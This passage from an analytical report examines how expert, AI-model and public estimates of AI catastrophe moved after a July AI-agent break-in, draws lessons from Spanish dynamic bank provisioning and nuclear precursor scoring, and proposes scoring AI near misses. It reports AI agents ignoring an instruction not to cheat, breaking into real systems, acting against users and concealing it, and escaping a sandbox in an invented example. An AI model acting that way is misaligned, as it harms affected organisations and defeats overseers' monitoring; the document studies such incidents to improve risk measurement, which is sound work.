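The tenth wave did not repeat these questions. It asked about benefits such as longer lives and faster economic growth, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. It closed on July 7, nine days before Hugging Face announced the attack. The institute has good data on the risk questions from before the incidents but does not appear to have collected any since for comparison.

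The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, reported far more alarming results than LEAP's. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, while LEAP's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3 percent. The survey came out in June, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes, so the experts were not reacting to the break-in. Readers could easily think they were, because Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* mentioned the survey and the break-in together in late July. The survey also defined a catastrophe much more broadly than LEAP did, as any one of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy.

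### Forecasts made by AI models

In September the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a set of forecasts by AI models. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on an index of AI capabilities, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and gives probabilities with a short explanation, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The institute repeats this weekly and publishes the median and each model's forecast.

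The table compares AIRO's forecasts of an AI-caused global catastrophe on September 10 with those of LEAP's experts.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, May–June, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, May–June, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, May–June, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, September 10, no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

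AIRO's figure for 2050 is three times the experts' figure, but the difference can't be attributed to the summer's incidents alone, because the institute asked different forecasters and describes the two questions as similar rather than identical. The AI models' forecasts for 2050, all made on the same day, ranged from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra). Opus 5 could read about the July break-in and still gave a lower figure than the human experts had given before the break-in.

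AIRO has no forecasts from before July. Its weekly forecasts could show whether estimates decline from now on, but the median can also move when the institute replaces a model, so it is safer to follow one model at a time. Suppose the two middle forecasts in September were 5.5 and 6.5 percent, giving the published median of 6 percent. If a new model with a forecast of 7 percent had replaced Opus 5, the median would have risen to 6.75 percent even if no model had changed its forecast.

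Researchers could also run an experiment with AI forecasters that is impossible with people. They could ask the same model for two forecasts, one using only web pages from before July 16 and one using everything published since. The difference would show fairly cleanly how much the incident changed the forecast, if the model's training data ended before July.

AI models are now good forecasters of ordinary events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin too small to be statistically significant. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that researchers still need to learn how well this accuracy carries over to less conventional questions. Questions about unprecedented catastrophes are an extreme case, and it will be decades before anyone can check a forecast about 2050.

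### Polls that repeated a question

Polls of the general public are more frequent, but most of them ask a new sample each time. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives the dates and samples of several, including repeated questions from Pew and an earlier reading to compare with the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) provides a third pair of readings, from a Reuters/Ipsos poll. The last column of the table shows whether the readings were taken before and after the July break-in, or before and after a public alarm in September, when an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about AI.

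| Poll and question | Earlier reading | Later reading | Events in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | Nov. 1–7, 2021: about two concerned for each one excited | June 22–28, 2026 (3,488 adults): 52% concerned, 9% excited | Neither |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | March 19–23, 2026 (1,397 adults): 55% | Released Sept. 30, 2026: 53% | Both |
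| Reuters/Ipsos: AI has a negative effect on society | August 2026: 36% | Sept. 17–20, 2026 (1,277 adults): 39% | September only |

Reuters called the 39 percent a record since the question began in March, but chance could explain the rise. The standard error of a difference is the typical gap that random sampling would produce between two polls if opinion had not changed. If the August poll also had 1,277 respondents, it is:

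√(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points

The three-point rise is about 1.6 times its standard error. A change at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 12 percent of the time even if nobody had changed their mind. Pollsters would need roughly 2,000 people in each poll for a three-point change to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

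Asking the same people twice would measure the change much more precisely than comparing two different random groups. If 5 percent of the 1,277 respondents had turned negative since August and 2 percent had stopped being negative, the rise would still be three points, but it would be about four standard errors.

Quinnipiac's polls are more useful for judging the summer as a whole, because they were taken before and after both events. The share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives fell by two percentage points, which Quinnipiac calls little changed. If the two samples were of similar size, the true change was probably between a fall of six points and a rise of two. This is evidence against a large swing in general opinion, though someone could become much more worried about rogue AI agents without expecting them to affect their own daily life.

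Pew's series shows a much larger change, but all of it came before the break-in. Pew published the June figures on September 16, during the alarm, so readers could easily mistake them for a reaction to it. Pew also slightly changed its wording after 2021, when it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", but that is unlikely to explain a ratio rising from two to one to more than five to one. Concern therefore rose during years without an AI disaster, when disaster myopia would predict complacency. People may have been thinking about more familiar problems. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centers. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) reported in June that they viewed AI negatively even though they were using it more than ever.

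### Why September was a different kind of shock

Unlike the July news, which was about something AI agents had done, the September alarm was about what AI researchers believed. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent. As Axios points out, prominent figures had given similar numbers for years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction.

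People who already knew those numbers had little reason to change their estimates in September. Everyone else learned that some of the people building AI think it could kill everyone, so greater public concern would not necessarily be an overcorrection. But the number that spread most widely was not typical of expert opinion. LEAP's median expert gave a 2 percent chance, over a much longer period, to a catastrophe that most of humanity could survive.

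AI companies were also calling for slower development that month, and 69 percent of Reuters/Ipsos respondents said they had followed the news about it. In the same poll, 55 percent thought a slowdown would be good and 13 percent thought it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Without earlier answers to the same questions, it is unclear how much of this support was new. The Reuters/Ipsos trend can't isolate the effect of the break-in either, because the August reading came after the break-in.

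### Whether concern had faded by the fall

Concern was still widespread in October. In a poll by the research center AP-NORC, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). From October 9 to 13, Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults for ABC News and The Washington Post. Fifty-seven percent thought AI was bad for society, and 42 percent thought it was good (Political Wire, *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society*, 2026).

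The September and October polls can't reliably show whether concern rose or fell, because their questions and answer options were different. Among all respondents, the negative share was 39 percent in September and 57 percent in October. But half of the respondents in September's Reuters/Ipsos poll were unsure or gave no answer, while nearly everyone in the October poll chose a side. Among people who chose a side, the negative share was 78 percent in September and 58 percent in October. To find out whether concern has faded, pollsters would have to repeat the September questions in the same form, and they do not seem to have published any such results for November or December.

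### A risk felt "in my bones"

Most of these polls measure how people feel about AI, not how likely they think a disaster is. Someone can be very concerned about an outcome that they give a 1 percent chance. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Yet LEAP's public respondents gave even a disaster with 50 deaths a lower probability than the experts did.

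*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer who works for an AI safety organization, shows the difference. Before July, the writer put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 15 percent, but based that estimate on "vibes" and didn't really believe in the more extreme scenarios. The break-in removed what the writer calls a deeply held sense that "as nothing like this has ever happened, it never will". This is close to the threshold heuristic, except that the writer's stated estimate was never near zero.

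Some of what the writer learned justified a higher estimate of the risk. An AI agent had found reasons to ignore an explicit instruction not to cheat, and OpenAI had not known what its agents were doing. The writer also came to think that dangerous systems might arrive within two years, leaving governments less time to respond. How much the estimate should rise depends on how surprising the incident was. If someone starts at 10 percent and thinks such an incident is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, their estimate should rise to 18 percent. To justify 50 percent, the incident would have to be nine times as likely.

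The writer never gives a new number. In the post, they call a serious loss of control the "default path" unless society responds, but they also say society will probably leave that path and the world will probably still be here in fifty years. These statements are compatible with the old range of 5 to 15 percent. If the break-in affected experts in the same way, asking LEAP's questions again might show almost no change in their stated probabilities, even if many of them had begun to act on numbers they had previously only quoted.

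## Rules that banks were given to keep reserves steady

If risk estimates fall in quiet periods, one remedy is to make reserves depend less on them. Spain tried this from 2000 to 2016 with a countercyclical rule, a formula that made banks build up reserves in good years and let them draw on those reserves in bad ones. The Banco de España, the country's central bank and banking supervisor, had good reason to act because in 1999 Spanish banks held the smallest reserves against bad loans, relative to their lending, in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to *Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit supply* (Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues, 2012). By 2008 Spanish banks' reserves were among the largest in the group.

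### How the Spanish formula worked

When a borrower gets into trouble, the bank deducts the likely loss from its profits. This deduction is called a specific provision because it covers a particular loan. Specific provisions are very small in a boom and rise sharply in a recession, so a bank that makes no other kind looks most profitable just before a crisis. Spain added a second kind, the general or "dynamic" provision, which went into a fund that each bank kept for losses it had not yet traced to any loan.

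Trucharte and Saurina, in *Spanish Dynamic Provisions*, give the formula that applied from 2005:

General provision = α × ΔC + β × C − S

C is the bank's total loans at the end of the period, ΔC is the change in that total since the previous period, and S is the period's specific provisions. The first term makes a bank save more when its total loans grow, so a new loan that replaces a repaid one adds nothing. β is the average rate of specific provisions across all banks over the last credit cycle, so β × C is a through-the-cycle estimate, roughly what the bank would lose in an average year. A bank with smaller losses than that pays into the fund, and a bank with much larger losses draws on it.

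Suppose α is 1.5 percent and β is 0.8 percent for an invented bank.

| | Boom year | Slump year |
|---|---|---|
| Total loans at year end | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Growth in loans | 150 | 0 |
| α × growth | 2.25 | 0 |
| β × total loans | 8 | 8 |
| Specific provisions | 2 | 20 |
| Change in the fund | +8.25 | −12 |
| Total charge against profits | 10.25 | 8 |

With the fund, the bank's charge falls slightly between the boom and the slump, instead of rising from 2 to 20. The total charge is the specific provision plus the general one, so S cancels out and leaves α × ΔC + β × C. As long as the fund is neither full nor empty, the charge doesn't depend on how many borrowers default this year or how safe the bankers think their loans are.

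The fund could not exceed 125 percent of α times the bank's loans or fall below 33 percent of that amount (BBVA, *Dynamic provisioning*, 2011). For the invented bank, the ceiling is 18.75 and the floor is 4.95. Starting with an empty fund, the bank would reach the ceiling in a little over two years like the boom year. In the first slump year it would draw 12 from the full fund, leaving 6.75. In a second slump year it could draw only 1.8 before reaching the floor, and its charge would jump to 18.2.

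### What the fund did to lending

The formula affected banks differently depending on the kinds of loans they had made. Jimenez, Ongena and colleagues (2017), in *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply*, used these differences as a natural experiment. They compared how different banks treated the same firm at the same time, because a bank with risky customers might have cut its lending anyway. Their data came from Spain's credit register, which lists nearly every business loan above €6,000. They also applied the formula to each bank's loans at the end of 1998, before anyone had discussed the policy, so banks could not have rearranged their lending to suit it.

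*Macroprudential Policy and Credit Supply* (Peydró, 2016), by one of the four economists, summarizes the results. After the rule began in 2000, banks that had to save more cut their lending to a given firm by more than other banks did. But the firms borrowed elsewhere, and within three quarters there was no visible drop in the credit available to them and no effect on their size, employment or survival.

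During the crisis, firms could not easily switch banks. Firms whose banks had funds larger by one percentage point of loans when the crisis began received 9 points more credit, their employment grew 6 points faster, and they were 1 point more likely to survive. One percentage point is a big difference, since the average fund before the crisis was only about 1.25 percent of loans. The size of the effect on jobs is less certain than its direction, because the estimate in the study's 2012 draft was 2.7 points. Two of the four economists worked at the Banco de España, which had designed the scheme, though this also gave the team access to confidential loan records unavailable to outsiders.

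Banks found ways around the rule. Those with higher requirements shifted their lending toward firms that paid more interest, had more debt and later defaulted more often. Some lending moved to banks that the rule affected less, and to Spanish branches of foreign banks, which it did not cover. The general provision took 15 to 20 percent of banks' profits before provisions in the boom years, according to Trucharte and Saurina. Even so, the loans that required this provision more than tripled, from €541 billion at the end of 2000 to €1,730 billion at the end of 2007.

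BBVA, one of Spain's largest banks, concluded in 2011 that the rules had affected the cycle less than expected, especially in the downturn. This is compatible with the natural experiment, because banks with larger funds can lend more than their rivals in a crisis even while total lending collapses.

### Why the fund ran short

Spanish banks had €25.8 billion in their funds at the end of 2007 and €3.3 billion five years later. They made about €188 billion of specific provisions in those five years, so even at their peak the funds could have covered only 13.7 percent of that amount. The table shows how coverage varied.

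| Risk class | Typical loans | α | β | Share of 2008–2012 specific provisions that the peak fund could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Loans to governments and other banks | 0% | 0% | None |
| Low | Mortgages below 80% of the property's value | 0.6% | 0.11% | 13.3% |
| Medium-low | Mortgages above 80% of the property's value | 1.5% | 0.44% | 20.1% |
| Medium | Loans to small and medium-sized firms | 1.8% | 0.65% | 13.5% |
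| Medium-high | Loans for consumer durables | 2.0% | 1.10% | 6.2% |
| High | Credit cards and overdrafts | 2.5% | 1.64% | 8.6% |

The ceiling explains part of the shortfall. Spain's national commercial banks, taken together, had reached it by the end of 2004 and stayed at or just below it until the crisis, so in the last years of the boom they could add to their funds only as fast as the ceiling rose with their lending. But even if every bank had been at its ceiling in 2007, the funds would have totaled €27.8 billion, only about 15 percent of the provisions that followed.

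The estimate of average losses was also too low. Given the mix of loans at the end of 2007, β implied specific provisions of about €7 billion in an average year. Losses should exceed the average in bad years, but even spread over the whole period from 2000 to 2012, the €188 billion comes to more than €14 billion a year, twice what β implied.

In 2017, after the scheme had ended, Herring pointed out that an estimate based on the most recent cycle rests on one observation, so its margin of error is very large. If that cycle included no disaster, the formula leaves disasters out, as a banker who has never seen one might, so the remedy for disaster myopia can reproduce part of the error. Regulators could reduce this problem by averaging over several cycles or by including other countries' crises, although older and foreign experience may be less relevant.

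Still, an estimate that was too low by half was much better than one based on current losses. At the end of 2006, Spanish banks held €4.3 billion against losses they had identified and €23.1 billion in the general fund. Trucharte and Saurina, who also worked at the Banco de España, calculate that the banks the government later rescued had saved €7 billion in their funds, which reduced the cost to taxpayers by the same amount. This assumes those banks would not otherwise have kept the money.

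It may also be unfair to expect the fund to have covered a disaster. In banking theory, provisions cover the losses a bank expects on average, and capital, its shareholders' money, covers losses beyond that. Trucharte and Saurina cite an estimate that these unexpected losses are four or five times as large as the expected ones. On this view, the fund did what it was designed to do, and Spanish banks also needed more capital.

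### How common accounting rules ended the scheme

Spain could try the formula because the Banco de España both supervised banks and wrote their accounting rules. Elsewhere, supervisors would have had to persuade securities regulators, auditors and tax authorities. Supervisors like large reserves, but securities regulators want a bank's accounts to show investors how it did this year. In the invented slump, the bank has identified losses of 20 but reports a charge of 8, so an investor who looked only at its profits would not see that anything had gone wrong. Auditors were uneasy about vouching for losses that nobody could yet verify, and tax authorities dislike deductions for losses that may never happen.

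Spain answered the investors by requiring banks to publish the size of their funds every quarter, so a careful reader could work out what profits would have been without the funds.

Spain had to change the scheme when it adopted international accounting standards in 2005. Those standards let banks provide for losses only once there was evidence that they had occurred, not when they were merely expected. The IFRS Foundation's *Spanish provisions under IFRS*, a paper for a 2009 meeting of accounting standard-setters, explains how the Spanish provision fitted these rules. Banks could assess groups of similar loans together, using past loss rates and formulas. Spain presented its provision as one of these group assessments, covering losses that had already occurred but had not yet been matched to individual loans.

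In May 2016 the Banco de España amended its accounting rules, particularly the annex on credit risk (Management Solutions, *BdE Circular 4/2016 nuevo Anejo IX*, 2016). The dynamic provision ended that year. Newer standards in Europe and the United States require banks to hold reserves against expected losses, and Herring thinks they reflect the spirit of the Spanish rule. But banks estimate the losses themselves, partly from current conditions and economic forecasts, so the estimates can still fall during a boom.

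Herring had long favored common accounting standards, but the Spanish case made him reconsider. If an international standard had bound Spain 20 years earlier, nobody would have learned how the formula worked in practice. He suggests countries could keep their own rules and translate the results into a common form for investors.

### A buffer that regulators have to raise

The countercyclical capital buffer, part of the Basel III international banking rules agreed in 2010, has a similar purpose but leaves the timing to officials. When credit is growing too fast, a national authority can require banks to hold extra capital, normally up to 2.5 percent of their risk-weighted assets (a total in which riskier assets count for more). In a downturn, the authority can cancel the requirement so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. Spain's fund peaked at 1.23 percent of risk-weighted assets,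 about half of that maximum. Because the buffer is capital, it does not alter reported profits and so avoids the dispute over accounting.

The weakness of the countercyclical capital buffer is that officials have to recognize a dangerous boom and act while banks are doing well. According to the Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024), the Bank of England later calculated that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5 to 5 percent in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting loans. Officials would have had to demand more than the usual maximum when few people expected a crisis. During the 2010s, several countries, including Spain and the United States, left the buffer at zero. Spain's decision was not necessarily complacent, since its banks were still recovering from the crisis and there was no credit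 boom to restrain.

The pandemic also exposed the problem that a shock can come without a credit boom beforehand. The Bank of England released its buffer in 2020, but authorities that had kept theirs at zero had nothing to release. The Dutch central bank lowered other capital requirements in March 2020 and later drew on that experience when it chose a new standard rate for its buffer.

It is hard to say how much lending these releases saved. The Basel Committee's *Newsletter on positive cycle-neutral countercyclical capital buffer rates* notes that some banks may be reluctant to let their capital fall below a regulatory threshold in a crisis, even when the rules permit it, and may lend more readily if the authority removes the threshold. But governments were also guaranteeing business loans in 2020, so the amount banks lent that year does not by itself show what the releases achieved. The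 Spanish study, which compares banks lending to the same firm, is much stronger evidence that reserves built up in advance support lending.

Since then, more countries have adopted a "positive neutral" buffer, which applies even when risks look neither high nor low. By November 2024, at least 17 jurisdictions had introduced or were introducing one, with target rates from 0.5 to 2 percent. Spain's rate of 1 percent was due to take effect in October 2026, ten years after the dynamic provision ended. Some European countries have not adopted one, and Regulation Tomorrow (2025) describes a joint report by two EU bodies that includes their views.

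Under the original buffer, banks had no extra protection if the authority failed to notice a boom. With a positive neutral rate, they hold a moderate buffer even then, so a long quiet period does less damage. The rate can still be wrong. The Dutch authority based its 2 percent rate largely on the €12 billion that its banks lost at the worst point between 2007 and 2016, so the rate again relies heavily on one crisis.

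### Stress tests that become easier

In a stress test, supervisors invent a severe recession and calculate how much capital each bank would have left afterward. Stress tests address the main weakness of the Spanish formula because the scenario can include a disaster that did not occur in the last cycle. The scenario can also focus on a new danger, such as a type of loan that has grown quickly. Herring adds that publishing the results makes both banks and supervisors more accountable.

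A stress test is only as severe as its scenario, and supervisors who have seen few losses lately may choose a mild one. A scenario can also become too mild if it stays the same during a boom. Suppose house prices are normally 100 and would fall to 80 in a serious slump. When prices start at 100, a scenario with a 20 percent fall matches that slump. If a boom has lifted them to 130, the same 20 percent fall takes them only to 104, which is still above normal. Supervisors would need a fall of about 38 percent to bring prices down to 80.

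The Bank of England tries to prevent this by making its stress tests harsher when debt and asset prices suggest that the financial system is more vulnerable, as they do in a boom. Officials still have to decide which measures to trust and whether high prices are dangerous or justified.

Stress tests are also less useful once a crisis has started. They can ensure that banks enter it with more capital, but they do not automatically let banks use that capital. A bank that has lost money may still have to cut lending to meet its capital requirements, a problem that the Spanish fund eased.

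### Whether investors let a bank use its savings

Herring doubts that any of these reserves would help as much as regulators hope. If a bank draws down its reserves as losses mount, investors may sell its shares or refuse to lend to it. He saw a milder version of this in the United States after the 2008 crisis, when several large banks returned to profit by reversing earlier provisions and investors largely ignored the gains. He could find no evidence of how markets reacted as the Spanish funds ran down, and there may never be any because so much else happened in those years.

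In the natural experiment, Spanish banks with larger funds lent more during the crisis, so fear of investors did not stop them from using the money. But the effect was weaker at banks with more bad loans and more debt. Peydró interprets this as a sign that investors demanded more capital from these banks than regulators did.

Investors may be less alarmed when a bank draws on its fund under a published formula than when a regulator suddenly relaxes a requirement in the middle of a crisis. If every bank follows the same rule, investors learn little from a withdrawal beyond what they can learn from the bank's reported losses. But they may take a regulator's sudden decision as a sign that it knows something worse, and Herring warns that they could see it as an act of desperation.

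The Banco de España also cut the floor of the fund from 33 to 10 percent in late 2008 and to zero a year later, so that banks could use what remained. Banks with funds below the ceiling benefited most, but they increased their lending only in the quarters around each change. More of the credit went to heavily indebted firms and long-standing clients, which could mean weak banks were lending to failing customers to avoid admitting losses.

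### What to automate and what to leave to judgment

The best argument for an automatic rule is that it works when caution is hardest to argue for. Spanish supervisors did not have to persuade a profitable bank that its loans were riskier than they looked, because the bank had to make the provision either way. Under a discretionary system, they would have had to bargain with the bank when, as Herring observes, supervisors have the least influence.

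The rule kept the size of reserves from depending on bankers' beliefs, but it did not correct those beliefs, and bankers could still act on them in other decisions. They moved toward riskier borrowers, as one would expect if they thought the requirement was excessive and wanted to recover its cost.

A fixed formula can also fail in a crisis that its designers did not foresee. If the invented bank had to make specific provisions of 40 in one year instead of 20, the formula would require a withdrawal of 32. A full fund could supply only 13.8 before it reached the floor, leaving nothing for a second bad year. Trucharte and Saurina acknowledge that a sharp enough crisis could use up the fund very quickly. An official could instead ration the money over several years, or release it in a pandemic before many loans have gone bad.

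Judgment therefore seems more valuable in deciding how to use reserves than in deciding whether to build them. The harm from building them late supports this. In 2012, with Spain in recession and the fund nearly empty, banks had to make large new provisions against their property loans. For each percentage point increase in its banks' required provisions, a firm outside the property business lost at least 4 points of credit and was 1 point less likely to survive. The measure was not necessarily an overcorrection, because the banks did have property losses to recognize. But when the original rule made banks build reserves in 2000, firms found other lenders and suffered no detectable harm.

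Automatic rules still depend on the people who can rewrite them. The Spanish authorities revised theirs four times. In 2005, in the middle of the boom and three years before Spain needed the rule, they raised the amounts that banks had to pay into the fund but lowered its ceiling, which on balance slightly loosened the requirement for most banks. They did this to fit the new accounting standards, and there is no sign that they had come to think a crisis less likely. The change was technical, and few people outside banking had any reason to notice it.

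## Institutions that could keep AI risk weighting steady

Spain's central bank could write a formula for the country's banks because some borrowers default every year, which let it calculate an average loss. AI developers have no yearly record of catastrophes to average. They need a substitute for that data, or rules that set in advance when to reconsider a risk and who decides.

### Scoring near misses

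A precursor is a near miss or partial failure scored by how likely it was to end in disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began scoring such events in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Nuclear plants must report certain faults and shutdowns, and a national laboratory screens out about 85 percent of the reports. If an event still looks serious, an analyst marks the failed equipment in a computer model of the ways that plant could have an accident. The model calculates the chance that further failures would have damaged the reactor core. If a fault went unnoticed for months without causing a shutdown, the analyst calculates how much it raised the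 chance of core damage over that time. An event is normally a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million. If the result is at least 1 in 1,000, the event is a "significant" precursor, and the NRC reports it to Congress.

Analysts also look for faults that overlapped. For example, an emergency generator may have been broken for a month while its backup was out for maintenance for five of those days. Someone reading the two records separately could easily miss the five days when the plant had neither generator working.

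The most recent significant precursor dates from 2002. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cracks and corrosion at the top of its reactor vessel, and possible faults in its emergency cooling. No accident happened, but the NRC scored the combination at 6 in 1,000.

This kind of scoring works against disaster myopia because it produces evidence about risk even in years without accidents. No US power reactor suffered core damage between 2015 and 2024, but the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors in that period. The total was the lowest for any ten years of the program, but failures of emergency generators had become more common, with 16 such precursors in three years, which tied the record.

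Scoring incidents can also reduce overreaction. In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana shut down the reactor, and the fire brigade needed 41 minutes to put out the fire. The NRC's analysts estimated the chance of core damage at 6 in a million, too low for the event to count as a precursor at that plant.

The scores depend on the models, so an accident that nobody has modeled adds nothing to them. The NRC began including earthquakes for all types of fault only in 2018, and most of its plant models still leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those separately. An early NRC report, on the precursors of 1980 and 1981, had separate sections on why the scores might be too low and why they might be too high.

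Figures in *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, from the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), allow a rough check. Of 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005, 262 scored above 1 in a million, 26 above 1 in 1,000 and three above 1 in 10. Adding up the lowest and highest scores that fit these counts gives between 0.4 and 3.6 expected core-damage accidents. One happened, at Three Mile Island, so the total is about the right size. But more than four-fifths of it comes from the top three events, which may include Three Mile Island itself, so the check is almost no test of whether the hundreds of small scores are accurate.

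### An invented AI case

An AI company could score a near miss by checking which safeguards failed and how often the remaining ones fail in tests. Suppose an agent escapes from its sandbox and enters another company's network. The only safeguard left is a monitor that misses 1 attack in 20, and the company thinks 1 in 10 missed attacks would do severe harm. The score is 1/20 × 1/10, or 1 in 200. The table adds two milder near misses from the same quarter.

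| Near miss | Chance that it would have ended in severe harm |
|---|---|
| An agent deletes a customer's backup files | 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) |
| A filter for biological questions fails for an hour | 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) |
| An agent enters another company's network | 1 in 200 (0.5%) |
| Total for the quarter | 0.61% |

A company that counted only actual disasters would have recorded none for the quarter, but a year of such quarters would carry about a 2.4 percent chance of severe harm. If severe harm means $10 billion of damage, the expected loss is about $240 million a year, which managers can compare with the price of a better monitor.

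The 2.4 percent is very uncertain, because the network break-in makes up 82 percent of the total. If its score should have been 1 in 2,000, the yearly figure falls to about 0.6 percent, and if it should have been 1 in 50, the figure rises to about 8 percent. If such break-ins happen once a year instead of once a quarter, the figure is 0.9 percent. Unnoticed near misses would raise it.

Nuclear engineers have test records for pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable records of how an AI agent's escape turns into a catastrophe, so the "1 in 10" in this example is a guess. A company would do better to publish a range and have the same people score every event by the same method. Year-to-year changes could then be informative even if the estimates themselves are wrong.

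### Reporting incidents

A company cannot account for an incident in its risk assessments if it has not heard about it. In the fall of 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood a landing clearance and nearly hit a ridge in Virginia. United warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and flew into the ridge, killing all 92 people aboard.

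Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe their mistakes to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA waives penalties for most unintentional violations reported within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. NASA cannot punish anyone, which makes it easier for people to tell the truth. The system has received more than two million reports.

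AI law so far mostly covers the most serious events. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office will publish anonymous summaries starting in 2027. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines for a first report, ranging from 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health. The July break-in showed that California's definition can leave out the near misses that would be most useful for scoring.

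METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* partly fills this gap. It lists 44 cases in which an AI agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, and grades each by how far the agent overstepped and how much it did to hide this. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. The grades describe severity but, unlike the NRC's scores, do not give a probability of disaster.

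Of the 44 cases, 21 came from Anthropic's published safety documents, three from OpenAI's, two from companies that shared them anonymously, and 18 from METR's own tests. These numbers mainly reflect which companies publish details. A developer that discloses more will look worse than its rivals unless everyone has to report, or can report anonymously as pilots do. METR also cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not notice or did not share.

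### Why a count needs a denominator

Incident counts rise when people pay more attention. Common Dreams reported in 2026 that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, had found nearly 700 cases of AI "scheming" in posts on X, and that their frequency had risen almost fivefold in six months. If the use of AI agents tripled in that time, cases per hour of use rose by only about two-thirds. If users also became twice as likely to post about bad behavior, the true rate per hour of use fell.

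News coverage distorts counts in a similar way. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, has collected more than 1,200 incidents since 2020, but it depends on news reports. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, warns that it therefore overrepresents incidents that grab attention or fit a current debate. Such a count is likely to exaggerate the rise after a salient incident and the fall once reporters move on.

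A company's own searches can do the same. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three cases of Claude models breaking into real systems. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, they found a fourth case, from January, in a batch the search had missed. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The known total rose from zero to four within weeks, although the fourth case was more than six months old.

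Researchers need to divide incident counts by the right kind of exposure. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is 1 in 120 million. The second figure makes the models look more than 2,000 times safer, but only because it includes a huge number of transcripts in which the model had little or no opportunity to break into anything. The UK AI Security Institute found a much higher rate when it tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be between 11 and 35 percent.

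### Reviews on fixed dates

If an organization reconsiders a risk only after a failure, it will do so when people are most frightened. Regularly scheduled reviews also require staff to defend reassuring ratings during quiet periods. California's SB 53 partly does this by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

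Anthropic has gone furthest with regular public reports. Bowman and colleagues wrote a pilot report in October 2025 as practice for possible future obligations, and the company published full reports in February and August 2026. METR has also tried assessing several companies over a fixed period. Its pilot assessment covered February 16 to March 16, 2026, months before the break-in drew attention to such work.

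Regular reviews can still miss a rising risk. In their review of the August report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If their doubt is justified, the rating could stay "low" through several reviews while the risk grew.

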